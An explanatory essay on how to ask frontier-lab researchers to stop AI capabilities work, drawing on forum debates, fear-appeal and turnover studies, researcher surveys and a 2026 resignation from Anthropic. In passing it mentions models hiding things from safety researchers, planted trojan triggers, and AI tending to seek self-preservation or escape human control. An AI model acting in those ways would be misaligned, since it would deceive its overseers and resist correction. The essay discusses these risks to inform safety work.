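# What to offer AI researchers at frontier labs when asking them to stop capabilities work

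## The request to stop and the question of what to do instead

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Some people believe these companies are on course to build systems that nobody can control and that could kill everyone, and a few of these people have directly asked the companies' researchers to stop. A researcher who is persuaded still has to decide what to do instead. Since at least 2022, people who sympathize with the request have argued that it needs to come with an alternative, such as another job or project.

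People disagree about what researchers should do instead of capabilities work. Some favor research on making AI safe, others government work, and others building products on existing models. Some think a worried researcher does more good by staying in their current job. Many people reject the idea that researchers should stop, because they expect advanced AI to relieve a great deal of suffering and think delaying it needs to be justified.

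### What counts as stopping

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. *Capabilities work* is research or engineering whose direct purpose is to make those models more capable, such as devising a training method that lets the next model write longer programs without help. *Alignment research* tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, for example by looking for a way to train a model to admit when it has failed at a task. *Safety work* includes alignment research as well as evaluation, security, policy and public advocacy aimed at reducing risk from AI. Testing whether a new model would help an amateur make a pathogen is safety work, and so is campaigning for a law that requires the test.

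These labels describe a person's work, not their employer. Frontier labs also employ alignment researchers, and a person can leave a lab and continue capabilities work elsewhere. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several top researchers were leaving to launch Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to speed up machine-learning research and eventually automate it. The people asking researchers to stop don't have this kind of departure in mind.

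Some tasks are hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. The standard example is interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally to reach its answer. A tool that lets a safety researcher detect when a model is hiding something may also let an engineer see why the model is bad at arithmetic and fix the problem.

### From "stop" to "do this instead"

In April 2022 a writer who posts as lc on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, made the case for asking researchers to stop. The argument began with Israel's policy toward Iran's nuclear program. Israel builds missile defenses but doesn't trust them to be enough, so it also delays the program through sanctions, sabotage and attempts to get Iranian scientists to defect. In lc's view, the remark that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not much impress Israeli strategists, because that isn't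 certain and every day without the bomb is worth having.

lc extended the argument to AI. Many LessWrong readers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, would be worse than an Iranian bomb. Some had also given up hope that alignment research would succeed in time. Anyone who believes both should care a lot about delaying AGI, and persuading the top researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI to stop is a nonviolent way to do that. Yet lc found that the forum treated the idea as "quasi-taboo".

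The argument depends on pessimism about alignment, as lc acknowledged in saying that the worse the outlook for alignment, the more effort should go into slowing capabilities work. A reader who thinks alignment has a decent chance of success can accept every step of the argument about Iran and still prefer to work on alignment. The plan also depends on top researchers being scarce, which other commenters quickly disputed.

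lc tried the approach in a single chat-room conversation with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open language models, and then wanted an institution to do it properly. Its staff could talk to the same researchers more than once, compare ways of approaching them, and assess whether a given piece of research really brings AGI closer. With enough money, they could also help people find other careers, since some researchers may not know what else they could work on. lc did not volunteer to found the institution but begged readers to do so. In the comments, defenders of the plan said they did not want to pull out anyone doing genuine alignment research at DeepMind or move people from one AGI lab to another.

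The plan already included an alternative, but only after researchers had been persuaded. One sympathetic commenter wanted to present it at the start. Researchers should hear about "a specific alternative", the commenter wrote, because otherwise the message amounts to telling them to quit their jobs, "which nobody likes to hear". Alignment research was one candidate, but it might not be the best offer if, as the commenter assumed, people at OpenAI and DeepMind had entered the field for the possibilities of advanced AI and most were impatient to see them realized.

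To somebody who wants to find out what advanced AI can do, "solve alignment first" sounds a lot like "wait indefinitely". The commenter was guessing at motives and had no survey to go on, but the guess fits at least one prominent case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026, "I've been waiting for this my whole life," Axios reported. He was talking about the singularity, the point at which AI progress is supposed to move beyond what humans can predict, and he thought it had arrived. His eagerness doesn't show how his staff feel, but a recruiter who opens with "slow down" should expect to encounter the same feeling.

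The following year, Nate Soares, who had more standing in the field, made the same request. He then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since long before the current labs existed. In *Request* (2023), he called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked the people doing it to stop. He said there were "plenty of other similarly fun things" to do, such as working out why modern AI systems perform as well as they do. He preferred that this work happen in a network across organizations, whose members promise not to use what they learn to push capabilities before they understand what they are doing. He also said the stop should not be permanent, since he thinks humanity must build AGI eventually.

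The word "fun" is important to that offer because it appeals to researchers who like hard problems, and the offer gives them another one. It is much less clear whether the offer would satisfy someone who wants new medicines within the decade. For that person, the promise that AGI will come eventually may matter more, or not at all, depending on how long the wait is.

The offer also runs into the hard case above, because finding out why AI systems work so well is very close to interpretability, and readers of *Request* disagreed about whether interpretability research speeds up capabilities. One argued that good interpretability tools are debugging tools, which help engineers make faster progress, as they do in computer graphics. Another asked for a single major advance in AI that interpretability research had decisively shaped, and said the record showed almost no unintended help to capabilities.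 Someone then offered Hyena Hierarchy, a model design that might let models handle far longer texts. The paper describing it cites interpretability research, including Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The citation shows that the designers had read this work but not that they needed it, so the request for a decisive example is still mostly unmet. But debugging tools would mostly help inside companies, where nobody writes a paper about it, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence than it looks.

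The same skeptic proposed settling such disputes by measurement. Researchers would apply a proposed technique and record its effect on general ability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and on a safety goal, such as detecting trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model and activated by a trigger). The technique would count as safety work if it improved the safety score without changing the general score. This test is much better than relying on a researcher's own sense of doing good, but it misses insights that change no score now and later give an engineer elsewhere an idea for improving capabilities. Soares's promise among network members was meant to address that risk, though he did not name an existing network that had made it.

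Soares was asking only people who push capabilities "directly and purposefully", not those who do so occasionally, with regret, as a side effect of alignment research. One commenter objected that this excuses everyone, because any reader of such a post will place himself in the second group. Soares granted that some people who simply want to do capabilities research will convince themselves that it is alignment, but he thought it worth asking the many who make no such pretense. His distinction doesn't account for a further group. One forum commenter who does capabilities work at Anthropic, on purpose, has explained that this seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe on balance, with about a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake. That person is neither indifferent to the danger nor doing alignment research, and needs a different argument from the one Soares made.

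Job seekers asked which jobs the request covered. One reader who was struggling to find a safety job asked about writing the user interface at OpenAI, building infrastructure at a strong but not leading company, working for a hedge fund that invests in AI, and doing non-AI engineering at Google. The reply was to build applications of existing AI rather than advance the frontier, and to avoid interface and infrastructure jobs at any company that advances capabilities. This is much stricter than what Soares had asked. People who agree that researchers should "stop" can still disagree about which other jobs are acceptable.

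Others who replied rejected the request itself. One asked what good it could do while China exists. Another argued that the altruistic aim is for alignment to advance faster than capabilities, which can justify work that advances both, and that it would be selfish to gain a few more months at the expense of future generations. The bluntest applied Soares's word "antisocial" to not advancing AI, because holding back prolongs misery that a powerful technology could end. An alternative will satisfy someone who believes that only if it also brings the benefits.

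A separate forum post addressed researchers who already had doubts. According to the post, at least a few people doing capabilities work probably wanted to leave but hadn't. Their possible reasons for staying included pay (the post mentions salaries of around a million dollars a year), inertia, not knowing what else to do, and the thought that it might be better to influence the work from inside. The post suggested a scholarship with little paperwork for people leaving, along with personal advice, similar to the help existing groups give people entering AI safety. Nobody knew whether such help would lead anyone to leave. As a modest first step, the post proposed finding some worried researchers and asking them, which most others in the discussion had not done.

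The forum appeal *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to quit and includes a pre-written resignation email, but it gives little guidance on what to do afterwards. It assures readers that people as smart as they are will easily find another job, perhaps for less money, and offers personal help to anyone who has trouble.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

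For most of this history the labs' leaders were the people who had to be persuaded, but after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, some of them began asking for restraint themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September 2026 that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once a person has taken in the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to slow it for everyone. That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to the race. *the singularity paradox*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that many others have left for the same reasons but drawn less notice, because readers prefer stories about who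 left one company to join another. Unlike a company, which fears that its rivals will carry on if it stops alone, a researcher can stop without waiting for anyone else, but needs somewhere to go.

### Four tests for an alternative

One test of an offer is whether it meets the researcher's motives. People do capabilities work because they find the problems absorbing, want the results soon, think their lab is the careful one, and value the money and the company of clever colleagues. An offer can meet one of these motives without meeting the others.

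Some researchers may not be able to afford to stop without another paid job. One reader of *Request* suggested that alignment organizations hire as many people as possible to keep them out of capabilities work. Another replied that this would reward people for going into capabilities in the first place. The first reader then suggested paying slightly less than the market rate, which would weaken that incentive but also mean a pay cut for everyone who accepted.

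An important field can be short of people and still have few openings. The job seeker who wrote to Soares found safety positions hard to get, especially outside the United States, and was thinking of joining an AI company as a fallback. A researcher with years at a frontier lab is a stronger candidate, but still needs a vacancy or a funder.

The last test is whether the move reduces risk compared with the researcher staying. That depends on how much the lab loses, how much the new work contributes, and how much it accidentally advances capabilities. Another of Soares's readers used an imaginary plan to show how hard these effects are to weigh. The plan would bring dangerous AI closer by some amount of time if it failed, and cover a tenth of the distance to an aligned AGI if it succeeded. It would also have a 20% chance of gaining time by giving regulators evidence of danger that they could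 act on. The reader's real example was ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. Its published tests of GPT-4 may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals by itself. The reader estimated that this lost a few weeks at most, since others were already building similar things, and thought the benefits of the testing were much larger.

Discovery Loop shows why the last test has to be applied separately from the others. It exists and presumably suits its founders' motives and finances, but to anyone who fears advanced AI, it is a step in the wrong direction.

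## Why advice to quit meets resistance when it comes without an alternative

No published experiment has tested how frontier-lab researchers react when someone asks them to stop capabilities work, with or without an alternative. The case for offering one relies on research on other groups, mostly students reading health messages and employees leaving ordinary jobs. That research supports only a modest version of the case. A frightening message works about twice as well when it includes a response that would help, but it usually has some effect without one.

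### Fear without a response

A request to stop capabilities work usually opens with a warning that the listener's work may help to kill everyone. Psychologists call such a message a fear appeal. The best-known account of how fear appeals fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

In Witte's model, the listener first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it seems serious, they become afraid, and the fear pushes them to consider whether the recommended response would work (*response efficacy*) and whether they could carry it out (*self-efficacy*). If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the speaker as manipulative. When the message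 doesn't mention a response, listeners rely on past experience and earlier beliefs.

Telling researchers to quit is weak advice on its own. They may think that quitting achieves nothing because the lab will hire someone else, and they may not know where else to work. A job offer solves the second problem, but it solves the first only if the new job would itself reduce the risk from AI.

The evidence fits part of the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals produced both more compliance and more defensiveness. A shortened French version, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), reports the results as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Across more than a hundred articles, stronger appeals were correlated with changes in attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behavior (0.15), and somewhat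 more strongly with defensive reactions (0.20). Defensiveness was also slightly higher when the efficacy of the message was lower (-0.11).

But in the model, threat and efficacy also multiply each other, so a strong threat with a poor response should persuade no better than a weak threat. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction of this kind, and strong threats with poor responses still persuaded more people than weak threats did. They suspected that they had too few studies to detect the interaction, and a separate test fit the predicted pattern, so they declined to choose between the competing theories. They were less cautious in their advice to health campaigners, warning that a fear appeal without a workable recommendation could backfire, although their own data showed no negative effect on persuasion.

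Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested the boomerang idea on a larger collection of 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with a milder message or none, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29). A threat without such a statement therefore works less well but does not backfire on average. In 21 samples that allowed the comparison, high fear did no better than moderate fear.

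Some fear appeals ask people to give up a behavior that supports their self-esteem, such as smoking for committed smokers. When these appeals also mentioned death, their average effect was -0.11, the only negative average among all the categories that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared. The estimate comes from 18 samples and its interval runs from -0.41 to 0.18, so the negative result may well be due to chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the theory behind the comparison had failed. Still, these appeals are the closest match in this literature to telling researchers who take pride in their work that it could kill people.

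An alternative can make the recommended action look effective or feasible, and two reviews of fear appeals disagree about which matters more. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two in 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Messages explaining that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance and 0.31 without). An earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, concluded nearly the opposite, that strengthening people's belief in their ability to act matters most. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers rarely vary the two separately. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that did so and also measured intentions or behavior.

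If the vaccination result carries over to AI labs, researchers mainly need a reason to believe that leaving for a particular job would reduce the danger, and reassurance that clever people easily find other jobs is less useful. The result may not carry over, because most people already know they can get vaccinated, so telling them adds little, whereas a specialist in training large models may not know how to start a career in AI policy.

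There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to labs. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were about health, and about half of the samples were people aged 18 to 22. The 11 comparisons on environmental topics had an average effect of only 0.06. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations to environmental causes. Resigning from a frontier lab is a much bigger sacrifice than donating, so even a well-designed message will probably change researchers' opinions more often than it leads them to resign.

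Most fear-appeal research also concerns dangers that experts agree on, such as tetanus and smoking, so it makes sense to call people defensive when they reject the message. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will kill people. A researcher who rejects the warning may be avoiding an unpleasant thought or may have examined the argument and found it weak, and an observer can't easily tell which. A job offer would not answer the objections of a researcher who found the argument weak. A critic of one plan to convert capabilities researchers through private conversations noted that several prominent researchers had probably spent dozens of hours on arguments about AI risk and remained unconvinced.

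### Defending a freedom

People can also resist a message because they dislike being pushed. When they sense that someone is restricting what they may do or think, they become motivated to restore the lost freedom, a response the psychologist Jack Brehm called *reactance*. Refusing the request is the simplest way to restore that freedom. *When Visual Communication Backfires* explains that an attempt at persuasion can itself be the threat, even if the speaker has no power over the listener. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* adds that people also defend the freedom not to commit themselves to any position. Many engineers may resist for this reason, because they have never decided what they think about extinction and don't want a stranger to make them decide.

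Researchers measure reactance as a mixture of anger and hostile thoughts, a definition supported by a meta-analysis of 20 studies cited in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*. They also ask people directly whether a message threatened their freedom. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial of a video on eating less sugar, 4,013 participants rated statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." The same questions would suit a test of how lab researchers react to a pre-written resignation email.

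The wording of a message measurably affects reactance. *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people, varied the language of messages about changes to a smart thermostat. Excluding variation explained by the other factors in the analysis, language accounted for about 13% of the variation in how much people felt their freedom was threatened and 8% of the variation in anger. Messages that gave reasons for the change also produced less anger, with an average of 1.49 compared with 1.77 for messages that left them out. These differences are moderate, and nobody knows how large they would be if the message were about someone's career instead of a thermostat.

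People are also less willing to make larger sacrifices. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes a Swiss survey in which 81% of people were willing to pay more for local and seasonal food to reduce emissions, but only 43% would live in a smaller home and 40% would give up their car. Asking researchers to stop capabilities work is like asking people to give up their car.

An alternative might reduce reactance by giving the researcher something to choose. Someone told only to quit can show independence only by refusing, whereas someone considering three possible jobs can turn down two and still leave. None of these studies tested this, so it is an inference from the theory. It also depends on how the speaker makes the offer. "Quit and do alignment research" is still an order, and some researchers will hear it as two demands instead of one.

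### Doubting the problem because of the solution

Resistance can also change what people believe about the danger itself. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) argued that people become skeptical of a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. The research included three experiments with between 120 and 188 participants each (Duke University, *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, 2014).

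In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats all read the same statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then evaluated a proposed policy. When the policy emphasized a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it emphasized the free market, including new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy, but liberals showed a similar bias about crime. People who favored gun control played down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

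Researchers who are told that AI is dangerous and that the remedy is to resign have a similar motive to doubt the danger. If the effect applies to them, the same warning should seem more credible when it comes with an offer of attractive work. The labs already benefit from this, because a request to quit with no alternative has to compete with the more comfortable solution they offer staff, which is to stay and build the technology carefully.

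The size of the effect is doubtful. A 33-point gap from an experiment with fewer than 200 people is much larger than the 1 to 4 points that Voelkel and colleagues measured, although they measured different attitudes. They also found that the messages worked about equally well across party lines, which fits poorly with the idea that a message has to suit the audience's politics. According to Duke University's account, larger samples would give a clearer picture. Even if the effect is real, an attractive alternative may mislead people into accepting a weak argument about danger, or into accepting a strong one and then settling for work that does little to reduce the danger.

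### Wanting to leave and having somewhere to go

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon proposed that whether people quit a job depends on how much they want to leave and how easy leaving seems. They argued that how easy it seems depends largely on what other jobs people can see. Asking a researcher to quit without offering an alternative gives them a reason to want to leave but doesn't make leaving any easier.

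Later evidence for the second condition is weaker than the theory suggests. In a 1989 meta-analysis, Robert Steel and Rodger Griffeth found a correlation of about 0.13 between the alternatives people perceived and whether they later quit. Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner found a similarly small figure in a larger meta-analysis in 2000, while the intention to quit predicted leaving much better, at about 0.38. This may be partly because many studies follow people in one occupation during one period, when everyone faces much the same job market, so perceptions of it can't explain much of who leaves. Alternatives look more important in comparisons across periods. In 1987, Jeanne Carsten and Paul Spector found that dissatisfied workers were more likely to quit when unemployment was low.

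For frontier-lab researchers, "alternatives" needs a narrower meaning than it has in these studies. Someone who can train large models has plenty of other job options, but many of the most obvious ones involve more capabilities work, at a rival or at a startup like Discovery Loop. Encouraging them to look around may just move them to another lab. Anyone asking them to stop capabilities work therefore has to suggest particular jobs outside it, because they will find capabilities jobs without help.

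The timing of an offer may matter too. For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh interviewed 185 people who had left major roles, including former nuns, doctors and convicts. She described a sequence in which people first doubt the role, then look for alternatives and try them out in imagination or in practice. They commit to leaving at some turning point, often a particular event, and afterwards have to build an identity as someone who used to hold the role.

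If Ebaugh is right, an alternative helps most once a researcher has begun to have doubts. A researcher without doubts may treat the offer as ordinary recruitment, while one who has had them for a year may need a concrete option before moving any closer to leaving. But Ebaugh interviewed people who had left, so her method can't show that searching for alternatives causes people to leave. Others may have had the same doubts, looked at the same alternatives and stayed.

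### What happened at EleutherAI

The best-documented attempt to apply any of this to AI researchers is a conversation that lc had with members of EleutherAI and described in 2022. lc entered the alignment channel of EleutherAI's online chat and challenged the group's capabilities work. The members replied with a standard post defending their approach. lc answered that the post made no sense and explained why delaying dangerous AI even briefly was worthwhile. EleutherAI member Leo Gao and a couple of others then argued politely with lc for about an hour.

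By the end, some members had conceded that it was a bad idea to publish a blog post on rotary embeddings, which give a language model information about word order. Some also admitted to a possibly unhealthy interest in publishing "cool stuff", however dangerous. According to lc, the group soon began trying to use its language models for alignment research and took other steps as well.

lc believed that the conversation had helped but wasn't sure. There are good reasons to doubt it. The account comes from the person who did the persuading, and EleutherAI had already alluded to the later steps in its own post, so it might have taken them anyway. lc also wondered whether the group's research had ever brought AGI closer, in which case stopping it would have gained little.

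The members listened even though lc began with criticism and offered no job or funding, which doesn't fit neatly with the claim that people need an alternative. But they already had one, since they could do alignment research with the same models and colleagues without resigning. Switching projects within a nonprofit is much easier than leaving a company that pays extremely well.

### Friendly and hostile approaches

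The members of EleutherAI also agreed with lc about the danger before the conversation began. One commenter thought this was why lc's blunt approach had worked, and lc confirmed choosing it for that reason. The commenter expected it to fail with researchers who don't share the fear. Those researchers would tell the critic to go away and be quicker to reject better arguments later because they had "already heard" the case. He advised treating capabilities researchers as future allies and starting from what they already believe. Another commenter pointed out that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not see alignment the way EleutherAI's members did, and that accusing DeepMind staff of "speeding up the deaths of everyone on the planet" would go badly. lc accepted that each lab would need a different approach and wanted to experiment.

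Someone else in the discussion was more hopeful about angry reactions and suggested that people get really angry at a strange idea only when they suspect it might be true. But according to reactance theory, people also get angry when they feel pushed, whatever they think of the idea. The critic therefore can't learn much from an angry reply about whether the argument is working.

A friendly approach also has drawbacks. One commenter complained that people worried about AI were so afraid of offending powerful groups that an unwritten rule kept them from discussing confrontation at all. Another had argued for years against antagonizing the industry, reasoning that warnings about AI would carry more weight if the industry's own experts joined in. He later came to favor asking researchers to stop, partly because AGI now seemed likely around 2030 instead of 2040, which left less time for patient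 persuasion. He still wanted a coordinated group to do the asking, not individuals acting alone.

The fear-appeal studies show that a blunt warning need not backfire on average, so the first commenter's prediction of lasting harm may be too pessimistic. But those studies mostly measured reactions to a single message, often on the same day, while the worry here is about a small community whose members talk to one another and remember who insulted them.

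### People who leave without a plan

Some people quit with nothing arranged, so an alternative isn't strictly necessary. Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell included such departures in their 1994 "unfolding model" of turnover. In their model, many departures begin with a shock, an event that makes a person think about leaving. Some people then compare their job with others, some follow a plan they had already made for such an event, and some leave without first looking for another job because their current one now conflicts with their values or goals.

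Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic because he would not contribute to the race. That sounds like a conflict of values, though it doesn't show whether he had another job lined up. Researchers like him may need less help leaving than staying out of capabilities work afterwards, when their savings shrink and other labs try to recruit them. An alternative would probably make the most difference to researchers who have doubts but have not faced such a sharp conflict.

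lc suggested testing different approaches against each other, and a basic version would be simple to design. An organization could randomly assign researchers to hear the request alone or with a specific offer, then record how pressured they felt and where they worked a year later. Finding enough participants would be difficult. Suppose the offer improved the response by 0.22 standard deviations, the gap that Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without efficacy statements. A study would need about 650 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if it counted only actual departures, which are rare. If hostile approaches do harden people, a failed version of the request would also cost the organization some of the people it most wanted to reach.

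## What researchers at the labs want, and how impatience limits the choice

Before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, a friend asked him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Hindustan Times profile published after he resigned, describes several possible reasons he stayed, and other lab researchers have similar ones.

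Researchers do capabilities work because they find the problems absorbing, want AI's benefits soon, believe a careful lab should build advanced AI first, or value the pay and standing. Some have also never thought hard about the risk, so they have nothing to weigh against these reasons. Most probably have more than one motive and may not know which matters most. For example, someone who loves the work can sincerely say they do it to cure cancer.

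### Coxon's reasons for staying

Coxon clearly enjoyed hard problems. He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he once spent an evening at a whiteboard with other contestants who later became his colleagues. Three of the six people on his team later worked for AI labs. He remembers GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as the "wow" moment, and he took up AI because he thought it was the most exciting opportunity on the planet. When OpenAI gave him early access to its first reasoning model, he tried it on a tricky crossword and marveled as it worked through the clues.

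He also knew about the danger. At school he had read *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about how advanced AI could escape human control. But he assumed that governments would slow development together if they ever had to, and his early years at OpenAI felt like a warm-up. That assumption let him be worried and excited at the same time, and a better job offer would not have given him a reason to question it.

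In 2026 Coxon moved to Anthropic because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before resigning, he arranged to switch from pretraining to safety research, but he still had a "feeling of impending doom". A week is too short to test whether safety research would have satisfied him, but he left even though the most obvious alternative to capabilities work was available at the same company.

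Money didn't keep him at Anthropic. He quit after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). He kept equity in OpenAI, so his case is less informative about researchers whose wealth all depends on one employer.

### What Coxon and his colleagues say about the labs

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation post, which explains why people keep building something they think could kill everyone. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. If he is right, the typical OpenAI researcher needs to think about the risk, while the typical Anthropic researcher needs a reason to believe that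 leaving won't help a worse company win.

Two people who still work at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

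Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon's description of Anthropic doesn't mention commercial pressure. That pressure makes the careful-lab motive look less pure, because a company that has to earn money and also believes it should win the race can convince itself that the two goals are the same.

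Coxon's description of OpenAI has less support, because it is one person's impression and at least some OpenAI staff are more frightened than Hubinger. The Free Press Journal reported that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But Williams works on safety, so "many" of his colleagues in capabilities research may still fit Coxon's description.

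Coxon was also less critical of Anthropic than his post may suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he was worried about what racing would lead to. He thought the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes amounted to "excessive paranoia" that helped justify pushing ahead. This is the most useful part of his account for anyone talking to researchers at a careful lab, because he treats the race as a factual belief that could be wrong. Someone who stays because of the race should care how fast the rivals are really moving and whether they would refuse to slow down if asked.

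### What surveys have found

No one seems to have surveyed a representative sample of frontier-lab staff about why they do their work. The larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom work elsewhere.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, conducted in 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The survey asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Among those who answered, 34.7% chose slower progress, 26.9% the current speed and 38.4% faster progress. Few chose the extremes, with 4.8% choosing "much slower" and 15.6% "much faster".

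Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed the worry about rivals, and the field was almost evenly split on how fast it wanted progress to be. A recruiter therefore can't assume that an AI researcher is or isn't impatient. The answers also predate three years of very fast progress, which may have made people more eager or more alarmed.

About 68% of the respondents thought good long-run outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 58% of all respondents, including nearly half of the optimists, gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. These optimists would learn nothing new from a warning that AI might kill everyone, because they have already weighed that risk and still favor AI.

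Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts "when we should build AGI": never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry respondents were more divided, and 36% preferred rapid development. But 66% of the sample were academics and only 16% worked in industry, a category that includes many companies besides frontier labs. The averages Field reports imply that about 14 industry respondents answered, so the 36% would be about five people.

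Field's survey is more useful for showing how many researchers have never thought hard about the risk. A third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew less about these ideas also worried less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

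Field concludes that some skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. His own experiment suggests that reading does little to change opinions, at least in small amounts. Participants read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed.

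In 2022 the psychologist Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about their views on AI risk. Field, who drew his list of common objections from 42 of the interviews, reports that Gates found machine-learning researchers preferred material written by people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. Most of these researchers, too, worked outside the frontier labs. Researchers inside the labs probably share the preference, which would be a reason not to open with a philosophical argument about extinction.

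### What lab staff say

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had done so before. All seven current lab researchers had thought about AI systems that improve themselves, and they said their colleagues regularly discussed the subject with their leaders' encouragement. Several academics had hardly considered it, and one PhD student said raising it could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

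This makes ignorance a weaker explanation for lab staff than for the field as a whole. Coxon could still be right that people at OpenAI had not *deeply* internalized the stakes, because a person can discuss self-improving AI every week at lunch and never connect it with their own work. The interviewers invited 182 people, and those who accepted may also be unusually interested in the subject.

Some participants mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. One former lab researcher said people inside were confident because they had watched one argument after another against fast progress turn out to be false. Both effects would concentrate impatience at the labs, since people who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to join, and what they see there makes the results feel close. But the interviews were about automation and its risks, so they offer only indirect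 evidence about motives.

The best evidence on what lab staff want from policy is the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). A copy of the signatory list saved on July 28 had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Coxon signed it, as did Leo Gao, who now works at OpenAI and had argued with lc in EleutherAI's chat four years earlier.

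The signatories are self-selected, and some are recruiters or salespeople, so the list can't show what the average researcher thinks. The signatories also asked for less than a slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed but said the current pace was not yet dangerous. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, thought it prudent to be able to slow down because AI models were doing more of his team's work every month. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, went further and said he feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

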